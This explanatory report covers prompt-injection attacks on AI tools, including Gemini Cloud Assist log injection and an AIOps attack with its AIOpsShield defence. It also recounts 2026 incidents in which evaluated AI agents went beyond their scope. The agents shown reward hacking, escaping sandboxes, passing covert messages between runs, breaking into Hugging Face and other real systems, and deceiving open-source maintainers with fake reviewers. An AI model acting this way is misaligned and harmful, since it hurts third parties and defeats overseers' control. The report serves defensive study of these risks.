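The security company Tenable used this to attack Gemini Cloud Assist, which explains logs to Google Cloud customers. In Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025), the attacker, who needs no account, sends a request to a mock victim's public service and puts instructions in the field for the browser's name. When the victim later opens the log and presses a button to have the entry explained, the assistant's summary includes the attacker's phishing link.

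The injected text began with characters that closed the log field, so the rest seemed to come from outside the field. Attackers used a similar forgery against CAI and STRIX. The interface also shortened the prompt, which hid the instructions until the user expanded it.

Tenable demonstrated the link in the summary and the fake login page it led to. It also suggested, without demonstrating, a worse attack that "should be possible", in which the assistant looks up the victim's cloud resources and puts the details into a link. The assistant had permission to query those resources.

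Google fixed this by no longer showing clickable links in log summaries. This blocks the easiest way to exploit the injection, but the injected text still reaches the model. An attacker might therefore make the assistant give a false explanation of an incident, and an analyst might act on that explanation.

Other tools collect text from outsiders in the same way. In an attack called Agentjacking, the security firm Tenet planted a fake bug report in Sentry, a service that gathers error messages from applications. According to The Hacker News, the attack worked against coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor 85% of the time.

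### Agents that repair what the logs describe

Some agents also act on what they read. AIOps (AI for IT operations) agents detect a fault, look for its cause in logs and other measurements, and propose or carry out a repair. Dario Pasquini, one of the researchers behind agent-phishing, led Kornaropoulos and other colleagues in the first security study of such systems. Their August 2025 paper, *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, assumes an attacker who can use the target's public website like anyone else and knows nothing about the agent behind it.

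Their automated attack has four stages:

1. It explores the site and lists the places that accept input.
2. It sends requests that are bound to fail, because applications tend to log errors along with the text that caused them. That text contains a false cause for the errors and a harmful repair.
3. The flood of errors sets off an alert, which starts the agent.
4. The agent finds the planted text in the logs and adopts the repair, which leaves the system open to a further attack.

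The researchers call this "adversarial reward-hacking" because the attacker offers the agent an easy way to complete its task. As in agent-phishing, the agent keeps working towards its user's goal.

The experiment covered three applications, two agent designs, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful repairs: installing software from the attacker's source, returning to an old version with known flaws, and weakening a security setting. Five runs of each combination made 180 trials, and the attack succeeded in 90% of them. (The breakdown of failures lists 20, which would make it 89%.)

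A trial counted as a success if the agent's proposed repair matched the attacker's. The 90% therefore measures how often the agent was fooled. An engineer who had to approve each repair could still have stopped some of the attacks. Another language model judged whether the repairs matched, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 judgments they checked by hand.

The attack had its lowest success rate, 82%, on a hotel-booking application, where an outsider could plant text only in web addresses and URL encoding garbled it. Attacks succeeded 84% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 96% against GPT-4o, so the better model was slightly more resistant.

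The study includes only old models. The agent-phishing results, which come from 2026 models, are a reason not to expect newer models to do much better.

The researchers also tried ten standard prompt injections, of the kind that tell a model to ignore its instructions, in the setup where their own attack worked best. None succeeded, and the agent identified the text as malicious in about half of the trials. Of three detectors trained to find such injections, Microsoft's and Meta's missed every instance of the new attack, and DataSentinel caught 15%.

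### Removing the attacker's words

Pasquini and colleagues propose AIOpsShield, a defence that finds the parts of the logs an outsider could write to, instead of judging whether a text is malicious. Before deploying the agent, the defender sends a unique marker through every input the application accepts, then searches the logs to see where it appears. A language model drafts a template for each kind of log entry, and the researchers recommend that a person check these templates.

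From then on, the software replaces the outsider's text with a label before the agent sees the entry. A username might become "User 12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell that one user caused fifty errors. Human staff can still read the original logs.

None of the attacks succeeded with AIOpsShield in place. The agent solved ordinary faults in 17 of 36 test runs, compared with 18 without the defence.

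The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the defence finds the exposed fields with the same program that the attack uses to fill them. An attacker who finds a field that the program missed could get through. But the company has an advantage, since it can read its own source code and add any inputs that the program missed.

A harder problem in security work is that an analyst investigating a break-in often needs to see what visitors typed. If someone attacks the shop's database through its search box, the search terms are the evidence, and AIOpsShield would hide them from the copilot. The faults in the test were things like a wrong network port or a missing database user, which the agent could diagnose without that text.

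Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to work on AI systems that investigate security incidents, but they did not test the attack or the defence on such systems. One compromise would be to have a copilot with no tools read the original text and fill in a form with fixed fields, such as the type of attack and the affected page. A second agent could then act on the form without seeing the attacker's words. The first copilot could still choose the wrong category, but it could not pass on a repair the attacker had designed.

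### Who writes the input and who sees the action

| Case | Who controls the input | What is exposed | Customers behind one break-in | Human check before the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly Fire | Anyone who can get files into a library | The user's machine | One, though many may review the same library | None, unless the classifier objects |
| CodeRabbit | Anyone with a free trial | The vendor's server | More than 80,000 installations | None |
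| Gemini Cloud Assist | Anyone who can reach a public service | The analyst's login, and possibly cloud data | One, though an attacker could target many | The analyst has to follow the link |
| AIOps agents | Anyone who can reach the website | The systems the agent manages | Usually one | Depends on how the company runs the agent |

Friendly Fire requires the most work from the attacker, who has to publish a library that people want to check or compromise an existing one. By comparison, planting text in a log takes a single web request.

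One successful attack on CodeRabbit could have reached every customer, whichever model the company used. A company comparing review services therefore learns more by asking where the analysis tools run and what keys they can read than by asking which model writes the comments.

Human review depends on what the reviewer sees. The analyst who reads Gemini's summary is the target of the attack, so their review doesn't protect against it. An engineer who approves an AIOps repair may be misled in a similar way. In one of Pasquini and colleagues' examples, the agent looked up the web server's exact version and added it to the attacker's false diagnosis, which made the diagnosis more convincing.

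The original log entry would have been a better guide. It recorded a failed attempt to follow another user on a social network, with advice on upgrading the web server in place of that user's name. An approval screen that shows the source of each recommendation would give the engineer a chance to notice this.

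## OpenAI's internal cyber evaluation and the breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to get a passing score on a test of hacking ability. Nobody had hijacked them, whereas in most of the cases so far, an outsider attacked an AI tool or set a trap for it.

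Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the intrusion as the company understood it on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. In August, OpenAI published a technical report based on its own records. The research groups METR and Redwood Research sent three people to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Its agreed scope did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the company investigated, so the evidence on those points comes mainly from OpenAI.

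### The evaluation environment

Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* identifies the test as ExploitGym, a benchmark developed by a team led by UC Berkeley. Each of its 898 tasks gives the agent a vulnerability in a program. The agent has to turn the vulnerability into a working attack and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. Agents were told they would fail if they got the flag any other way.

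OpenAI gave each run its own container, with tools such as a command shell and a browser, and controlled the network separately. The containers had no direct internet access. Agents installed software through JFrog's Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted itself. Artifactory downloads packages from public sources and keeps copies, so the containers don't have to contact those sources. Many runs used the same Artifactory login.

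OpenAI (2026) said in its first disclosure that the models had reduced refusals because the test was meant to measure their full hacking ability. OpenAI also ran them without the filters, system prompts and automatic reviewer that it uses in its products. A conventional security tool monitored the environment for suspicious activity, but OpenAI's monitoring of models' written reasoning had focused on internal coding work instead of research runs like these.

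The agents in the attack ran on either GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, or an unreleased research model trained for persistence and for working with other agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the research model powered about 95% of the attack's agents.

### From a stray file to an outage

The first signs of trouble came during training on 8 May, when an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't reach. It tried and failed to get to the internet through Artifactory, a package service, but left a file there. Four days later, an agent that lacked a different file left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, and they began using Artifactory to exchange messages.

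On 26 May, agents reached the internet through Artifactory for the first time. An OpenAI team noticed some message-board activity and forbidden internet access at about the same time.

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The security tool raised an alert the next day because something was scanning machines in the research environment. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other systems. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

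Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic knocked Artifactory offline. Responders found the administrator-level break-in on 5 July. They rebuilt the service, removed the shared login from new runs and blocked the vulnerable routes. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

### The intrusion

Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. The same day, they started a new message board by writing messages in Artifactory folder names. On 9 July, two agents independently took control of the virtual machines containing their sandboxes. When one of them tried to connect to the internet, OpenAI's outbound filter blocked it, so the agent went through Artifactory instead.

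On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' access keys in a public dataset and posted them to the board. The next day, agents uploaded malicious datasets that caused Hugging Face's servers to reveal credentials and then to run the agents' commands. Within 13 hours of first running commands on one server, the agents had administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together).

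Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues could not determine why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

OpenAI still didn't know that its agents were responsible when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI received its own alert on 19 July, when agents were attacking its internal infrastructure. The next day, it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI made the connection because Hugging Face had already cancelled some of them while responding to its own intrusion. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

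### The damage

| Affected systems | Extent |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face's servers | Agents ran code on 41 production servers and took full control of at least one underlying machine |
| Hugging Face's clusters | Administrator-level access to one connected cluster, and a highly privileged container created in another |
| Hugging Face's code and data | Four private code repositories downloaded, along with private data that included a 731-megabyte file from a user's account |
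| Other companies' services | Four accounts on four services, entered with credentials that were already public |
| OpenAI's own infrastructure | 956 stored secrets read on 19 July, and 22 administrator accounts for responders to remove |

Hugging Face later recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents, according to the timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). In its July disclosure, the company said it had found no tampering with public models or datasets. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

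### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as its designers meant. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to where the original was stored, copied it and received full credit. Training of this kind strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, so giving credit for cheating makes it more likely. OpenAI found that agents probed and exploited their surroundings more often as one of the research model's training runs went on.

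ExploitGym gave the agents a strong reason to cheat because many of its tasks may be impossible. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason longer.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI and Hugging Face had both first described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers, but within hours of starting the main board, agents had already worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scoring program to check their transcripts for cheating. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could simply have submitted the flags.

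The two explanations overlap. Of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, an AI classifier labelled 97 as interested in the scoring program and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. Wijk and colleagues didn't check these labels in detail. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts, and warn that it may have described the agents too charitably.

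The agents understood the limits of the task, which OpenAI had stated in their instructions, but ignored them when the permitted method didn't work. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, but of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in.

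### An allowed service became the way out

OpenAI's outbound filter blocked agents from connecting to the internet directly, but Artifactory, the package service, needed outside access to fetch packages. By making Artifactory fetch from an address of their choice, the agents gained much of the access that their containers lacked. This technique, server-side request forgery, also threatens pentesting agents.

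The repairs in early July fixed particular flaws, and on 6 July three attempts to reach outside addresses failed. But every container could still use a complicated, internet-connected program, and within two days the agents found another flaw in it.

In the shop test, the worker's list of permitted destinations might include a similar exception for software updates. An operator can avoid the risk by installing the tools before the test or copying the approved packages to a server with no outside connection.

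### Shared credentials joined separate runs

OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. The containers kept their files and programs separate, but the shared Artifactory login let them all read and write in the same place. The first message board did not require exploiting a vulnerability. In late June, agents also used the login as a starting point for gaining administrator rights.

Giving each run its own login would have made misuse easier to trace, but it would not have prevented the second board, which, according to Willison's timeline, used a part of Artifactory that accepted new folders without a login. To keep runs apart, the operator also has to prevent each run from reading what the others have stored.

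About 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, so a key or technique that one agent found became available to the rest. Some agents risked ruining their own runs to collect information for the group. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached.

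A stolen signing key and forging code stayed in Artifactory's storage after the run that left them there had ended. On 19 July, agents using a different unreleased model found them and used them to regain administrator rights. A pentest firm's shared package cache could let an intruder move from one engagement to the next in a similar way, much like the altered tool files in RedAmon.

### Staff saw the alerts but missed their meaning

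By 27 June, two weeks before agents ran their first command at Hugging Face, responders had identified the message board and the use of Artifactory as a route to other systems. Stopping the evaluation then would have given OpenAI time to close that route.

OpenAI does not say why it let the run continue. One likely explanation is that a hacking test normally produces port scans and break-in attempts. The important question was whether the test had stayed within its limits, but tracing the alert to an authorised test can seem to settle the matter.

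The outage led to a second investigation, and this time responders treated the problem as a compromised server and repaired the server. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or what the communication between agents meant. Yet one OpenAI team had noticed activity on the board in late May, and responders had seen it again on 27 June, so the warning signs had not reached those leaders.

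Even after the successful detection on 19 July, the shutdown was slow. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, but responders only began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In between, the agents read the 956 secrets and took control of a machine that hosted Artifactory.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That claim benefits from hindsight, because its researchers improved their detection methods while studying this incident. The June alert also came much earlier than that, so new monitoring will help only if the people who receive its alerts are required to act on them.

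### A badly built sandbox or agents that outgrew it

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that isolating whatever runs code and limiting what each credential can do are lessons older than AI. On this reading, only the attacker's speed and independence were new. Good evidence supports this view. OpenAI gave supposedly separate runs a shared service that they could write to, and restarted them after a serious break-in. On 19 July, the agents gained control of a host through an already public Linux flaw. They then spread through accounts that had more permissions than they needed, according to OpenAI's conference talk, which Willison summarises.

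The other reading is that the agents had become too capable for an ordinary sandbox. They found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, a commercial product, and found another way through it soon after OpenAI made repairs. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) reports that JFrog credited OpenAI with eight vulnerabilities in its release notes. The agents may have found fewer during the incident, because OpenAI's models discovered some flaws in a later review. The agents also broke into Hugging Face, whose defences did not depend on how OpenAI built its sandbox. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) warn that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

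The first explanation fits May and June better, because the agents needed no special skill to leave notes for one another and OpenAI had time to respond. The second fits July, when the agents overcame the repairs. OpenAI's design was also fairly conventional, with containers, an outbound filter and an internal package source. Other organisations later reviewed their own cyber tests and found some that had reached real systems.

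For an operator, removing the agents' route to the internet is safer than relying on repairs to known flaws, because agents can find new ones. A flaw in Artifactory could not have given the agents internet access if Artifactory had been unable to reach the internet, either directly or through another machine.

Removing the route works only if the agents can't create another one. After taking over part of OpenAI's cloud system on 19 July, the agents set up load balancers, which direct incoming traffic, and may have exposed some internal machines to the internet. This is another reason to keep network controls out of their reach. Researchers have begun to test directly how well virtual machines contain such agents.

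### What a company's own red team can use

OpenAI has changed its infrastructure, monitoring and training. A red team, which attacks a company's systems to test them, can adopt many of these changes on a smaller scale.

| OpenAI's remedy | Use for a company's red team |
|---|---|
| No direct or indirect internet access for high-risk runs | Suitable for practice on copies of systems. A live test needs a route to the target and nothing else |
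| Virtual machines, with separate network controls at the sandbox and around the wider cluster | Suitable, if the outer control uses credentials that the agent can't reach |
| Decoys that raise an alert | Suitable and cheap, even for a small team |
| Staff on call around the clock, with power to end a run | Suitable, though a small team can run the agent only while someone is on duty |
| Automatic monitoring of the model's reasoning | Depends on whether the model's vendor provides the reasoning. Commands and network traffic are available either way |
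| Training that discourages cheating and unauthorised access | Mostly up to the vendor |

OpenAI's new rule for serious alerts may be the most useful change for a red team. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. On 27 June, the run continued unless someone decided to stop it. A red team can add the new rule to its rules of engagement at no cost, but it also needs a stop button that works quickly on every run.

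A red team can also keep safeguards that OpenAI switched off. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software from Codex, its coding agent. The models' tendency to compromise outside systems fell to less than 1% of its previous level. A separate AI reviewer would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI checked. These are the company's own results, and even a hundredfold drop could leave some attempts among tens of thousands of runs. The instructions and the reviewer are worth adding to the network controls but can't replace them.

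Pentesting agents can also face impossible tasks, because a well-defended target may have no flaw they can exploit. If the harness accepts only a successful break-in, the agent has a reason to try breaking in elsewhere. The red team should accept "no flaw found" as a valid result. It should also limit how long the agent may keep trying, since OpenAI's agents strayed more often when they had longer to work.

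Hugging Face also advises having an AI model ready before an investigation. When it asked commercial models to analyse the attack, their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company. A red team's logs contain similar material, so a company planning a red-team exercise should choose and test such a model before it needs one.

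## Cyber tests by Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute that reached real systems

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July 2026 led Anthropic to search its own hacking tests for signs that its Claude models had reached the internet. Anthropic found break-ins at three organisations, all during tests in environments built by Irregular, a company that AI developers hire to test models before release. A few days later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents in one of its own tests had been attacking real people and a real software project. None of these agents had to break out of a sandbox, because they already had a route to the internet.

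### Three incidents in Irregular's environments

Each model attempted a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player breaks into a machine to retrieve hidden data. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but it was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular that neither company had noticed. The models ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's public products, though they kept their safety training. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs that found three incidents across six of them.

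In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real business. Its task was to find a user's name in a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without success, then searched for anything else that belonged to the fictional company. It found the real business, which had nearly the same name, downloaded its users' email addresses, read their data and deleted an account. In all four runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that the system was real but continued the attack.

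Claude Mythos 5 found a document that told the fictional company's new developers to install a Python package that didn't exist. Anyone who published a package under that name could run code on the developers' machines, so the model set out to publish a malicious one on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It needed an email address to register, and a phone number to get the email address. It took hundreds of actions looking for a phone number, and at one point tried to find cryptocurrency to pay for one. It eventually found a free email provider that PyPI accepted.

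PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the company's live database.

In the third incident, an unreleased research model's target machine shut down on schedule after 24 hours. The model scanned about 9,000 addresses looking for it and broke into one company's application with basic techniques, including SQL injection. It stopped when it identified the company as real.

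Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests that day and had found the three incidents by 24 July. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. It managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

### The incident that the first search missed

To save time, Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the transcripts in which a model might have had internet access, but the agent missed some. Anthropic found the missed transcripts in August while collecting transcripts for METR, the research group that had investigated OpenAI's incident. They included a record of a fourth break-in, from January, which Anthropic disclosed in September.

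An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its target by giving it a network address that another machine was using. The model recognised that the task was impossible and issued a command to end it, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the harness. The model tried to end the task seven more times. It also looked for other ways to finish the task, and found an unrelated party's machine on the internet. A password in a file there gave it administrator access. It collected more credentials, changed the machine's settings and read one person's personal information before its budget ran out.

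The research model later got out by the same route, so the opening had existed for months.

After this discovery, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. It provides much better evidence than the July search, but finding the known cases again mainly shows that the method works on similar cases.

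### Irregular's explanation

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, focuses on the case in which a fictional company shared its name with a real one. The exercise tested whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a production database. Irregular normally checks that its fictional names aren't already in use, but the check missed a little-known website. The instructions gave the target's name and its addresses inside the simulated network, and in most runs the models stayed inside that network.

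The same exercise also led to incidents with other developers' models. OpenAI says Irregular notified it on 29 July of a similar incident, in which OpenAI's models had also been told they had no internet access. Meta has disclosed a breach by one of its models during an Irregular test, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*.

Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Its logs are full of attacks that belong to the exercise, so ordinary monitoring tools flag nearly everything. This problem probably affected OpenAI's responders in June too. But a monitor can detect a connection from a supposedly offline environment to a public address without identifying an attack, and any such connection is a reason to stop.

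Some of Irregular's account is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's. Irregular traces the problem to a single scenario, whereas Anthropic's first three incidents came from three different ones. The Record quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who points out that the post gives no dates, no named people responsible for the repairs and no criteria that an outsider could check. Woodward also notes that Irregular's plan to keep rechecking fictional names would mainly help if the real website appeared after the exercise was designed, and Irregular doesn't say whether it did. (The Record also faults the post for not saying whether Irregular had notified the victims. The post does say that the affected parties were notified, but gives no details.)

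Irregular argues that the incident reveals nothing notable about any model, because the real website was so poorly secured that most leading models could break into it. That may be true of the models' abilities, but it doesn't explain why they kept attacking once they had signs that the target was real.

### Anthropic changes its diagnosis

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It had told the models that they were in a simulation, and good exercises normally have realistic targets. It was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models had stopped on its own.

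By September, the company had concluded that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. Its alignment assessment, a study of whether the models behave as their developers intend, identified two faults. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way allows it to continue. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had called this "motivated reasoning". The other is recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

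Mythos 5 showed both faults most clearly. Early in its run, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because it didn't recognise the genuine security certificates and because the date was in 2026. The researchers showed each piece of evidence from the run to a fresh copy of the model, which judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had drawn that conclusion in about 1% of its actions.

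The researchers also replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. When they added stronger signs of a real system at the point where the model chose its plan, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays with or without those signs. Only a plain statement that a host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and in 22% of those replays it searched for a simulated way to upload it.

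Asking the model directly wasn't a reliable check either. It acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when the researchers told it the operators wouldn't read the reply.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified the company as real but treated it as a participant that the organisers had arranged to include. When the researchers asked who had authorised the attack, and whether the permission covered a real company's live system, its answers acknowledged every time that the permission did not.

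The research model's decision to stop, which Anthropic had found encouraging in July, may have been luck. When the researchers replayed the run from the moment the model recognised the company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts.

Anthropic found no single cause, but it regrets leaving one kind of exercise out of Mythos 5's training. In these exercises, the model faced a legitimate obstacle and earned a reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic had also made a version trained on them, but it released the one without them because employees found it more usable. In a later experiment, a version trained on more of these exercises showed less biased reasoning than the released one.

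These findings rest on replays of a few transcripts, often graded by AI models, and Anthropic has an interest in how people judge its products. Anthropic has signed an agreement that gives METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation. The replays are still good evidence against the July diagnosis because they changed the model's input and measured what it did next.

The operational failure still matters more to anyone who runs these agents, because an operator can isolate a network but can do little about how a vendor trained its model. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended.

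### AISI's test with open internet access

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which AISI deliberately gave agents access to the open internet so they could download tools. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises, and ran seven models on them 122 times in total. The agents worked in virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and the instructions didn't forbid the agents from using the internet in an attack or deceiving people.

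Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions outside the intended test, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents followed them. According to CyberScoop, Sol reused access tokens that another agent had left behind. Agents at OpenAI used Artifactory in much the same way to pass messages between supposedly separate runs.

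Most of the 19 actions belonged to one agent's attack on an open-source project. The agent searched GitHub for words from its exercise and found a project that it apparently mistook for part of the task. SC Media identifies the project as myNetwork. The agent submitted a code change that contained malware and emailed both maintainers under false names. It also used indirect prompt injection, planting instructions in a bug report for AI coding assistants to run a malicious script. It left a message for the next AI agent, falsely claiming that the change already had approval.

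Sinan Can Demir, an outsider, warned the maintainer that the change contained malware. The agent denied this, then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong. In its reasoning, it planned to wait a few minutes so the two comments wouldn't look coordinated. A human maintainer rejected the code.

AISI found no harm, but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. According to the technical report summarised in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026), one suspicious user ran the malware in an isolated environment, which the agent could briefly access. A less careful user might have run it on a normal computer.

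AISI's security team learned of the problem on the morning of 28 July, when general monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The agent had been using Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. Staff began reading the agent's transcript within minutes, and within about an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

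This was a much better response than OpenAI's in June, when staff let the test continue. But the agents had been acting outside the test's bounds since 25 July, and AISI had no monitoring designed for watching the test live. An agent that used only ordinary web connections might have gone unnoticed for longer.

In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. This may have encouraged it to look elsewhere, but it doesn't fully explain the misbehaviour, because agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. AISI remains unsure how far the agent recognised that it was dealing with real people.

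Willison finds the attacks on real targets unsurprising because AISI had removed the filters and left the network open. Those choices explain how the agent could reach the maintainers. They don't explain as well why it made up people and lied to strangers when it had been given a simulated network to break into, although deception is a standard technique in real attacks and nobody had prohibited it.

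### A false statement and a missing limit

The sentence "You do not have internet access" describes an environment but doesn't forbid anything. The network already blocks access when the sentence is true, but a false statement gives the model a reason to treat every real system as part of the simulation, as Mythos 5 did for most of its run. If the model discovers the mistake, it still has no rule to follow.

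AISI's agents had no such false information, but their instructions did not distinguish between downloading a tool and sending malware to a stranger. A human tester would probably have known the difference from law and professional custom. AISI says it was previously unclear whether models with alignment training needed to be told the difference.

None of Anthropic's prompts specified which systems were in scope either. Even without the false sentence, Opus 4.7 would have had no instruction to leave a similarly named company alone.

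Anthropic's replays give some idea of how much a written limit helps:

| Model | What the researchers added | Result in the replays |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | Never stopped |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the scope, just before the next action | Stopped 90% of the time |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | Stopped 40% of the time |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | Acted against the real site 69% of the time |
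| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23%, nearly always only to read |
| Opus 4.7 | A note in the user's instructions forbidding access | 0% |

A clear refusal of permission affected Opus 4.7's behaviour far more than proof that the company was real. A prompt should therefore state who has authorised the test and what the permission covers.

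The model also needs to have read the limit recently. Mythos 5 largely obeyed a reminder it had just read, but the effect weakened after a few turns of its own activity. A harness could repeat the scope before every action with little overhead. Anthropic tested the reminders only near points where the model was taking harmful actions, so the results don't show how well a limit works if the model has it from the beginning.

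Models can break even a stated limit. In a separate simulation, Anthropic gave models an exercise they could solve only by going outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than they would be in normal use, because another AI model was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models also caused harm only after correctly writing that the environment was fake. Even so, a written scope should only supplement an egress filter. It can, for example, allow downloads from GitHub but forbid the agent to submit code there.

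Permission to give up was also effective. The researchers replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that it could end the task without penalty if its environment had failed. In every replay, the model ended the task within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The Opus 4.6 run, in which the model tried to leave eight times, shows that the exit also has to work.

Monitors have a related weakness, because an agent's excuses can mislead them. Anthropic tested a monitor that reviews transcripts after the event. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, but about 50% when the researchers removed the model's reasoning from the transcript. In the research model's run, however, the monitor flagged the harm only because the model had written about it. An operator could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and investigate if either check raises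 an alarm.

### New rules for outside testers

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models after the incidents. It has since resumed them, and has asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

1. The test runs in a hardened sandbox that connects only to the model's own service, with the keys for that service kept outside. The tester verifies this before every evaluation.
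2. Before the evaluation, the model tries to escape from the sandbox under close human supervision, without internet access, and reports any success.
3. The tester confirms that the exercise has a solution.
4. The prompt states the permitted targets, actions and network limits. It phrases them as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and not as claims about the environment.
5. A monitor that knows the scope watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model leaves the scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

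If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

These rules cover each of the known failures, including the missing target and the false sentence. Anthropic says it also follows them internally. Enforcement is the weak point, because the company describes a commitment by testers but no inspection to confirm that they keep it.

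AISI is making similar changes. It already used detailed network controls in its other evaluations and is now building them into its cyber ranges. Staff will have to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. AISI is also adding live monitoring, checking that each task has a permitted solution, and searching past tests for similar behaviour. METR (2026), which runs its own evaluations, reports that an initial scan found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

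### What a client should verify

When a company hires a pentest firm, that firm builds the environment and runs the agents, and the company knows only what it has been told. Anthropic was in much the same position with Irregular.

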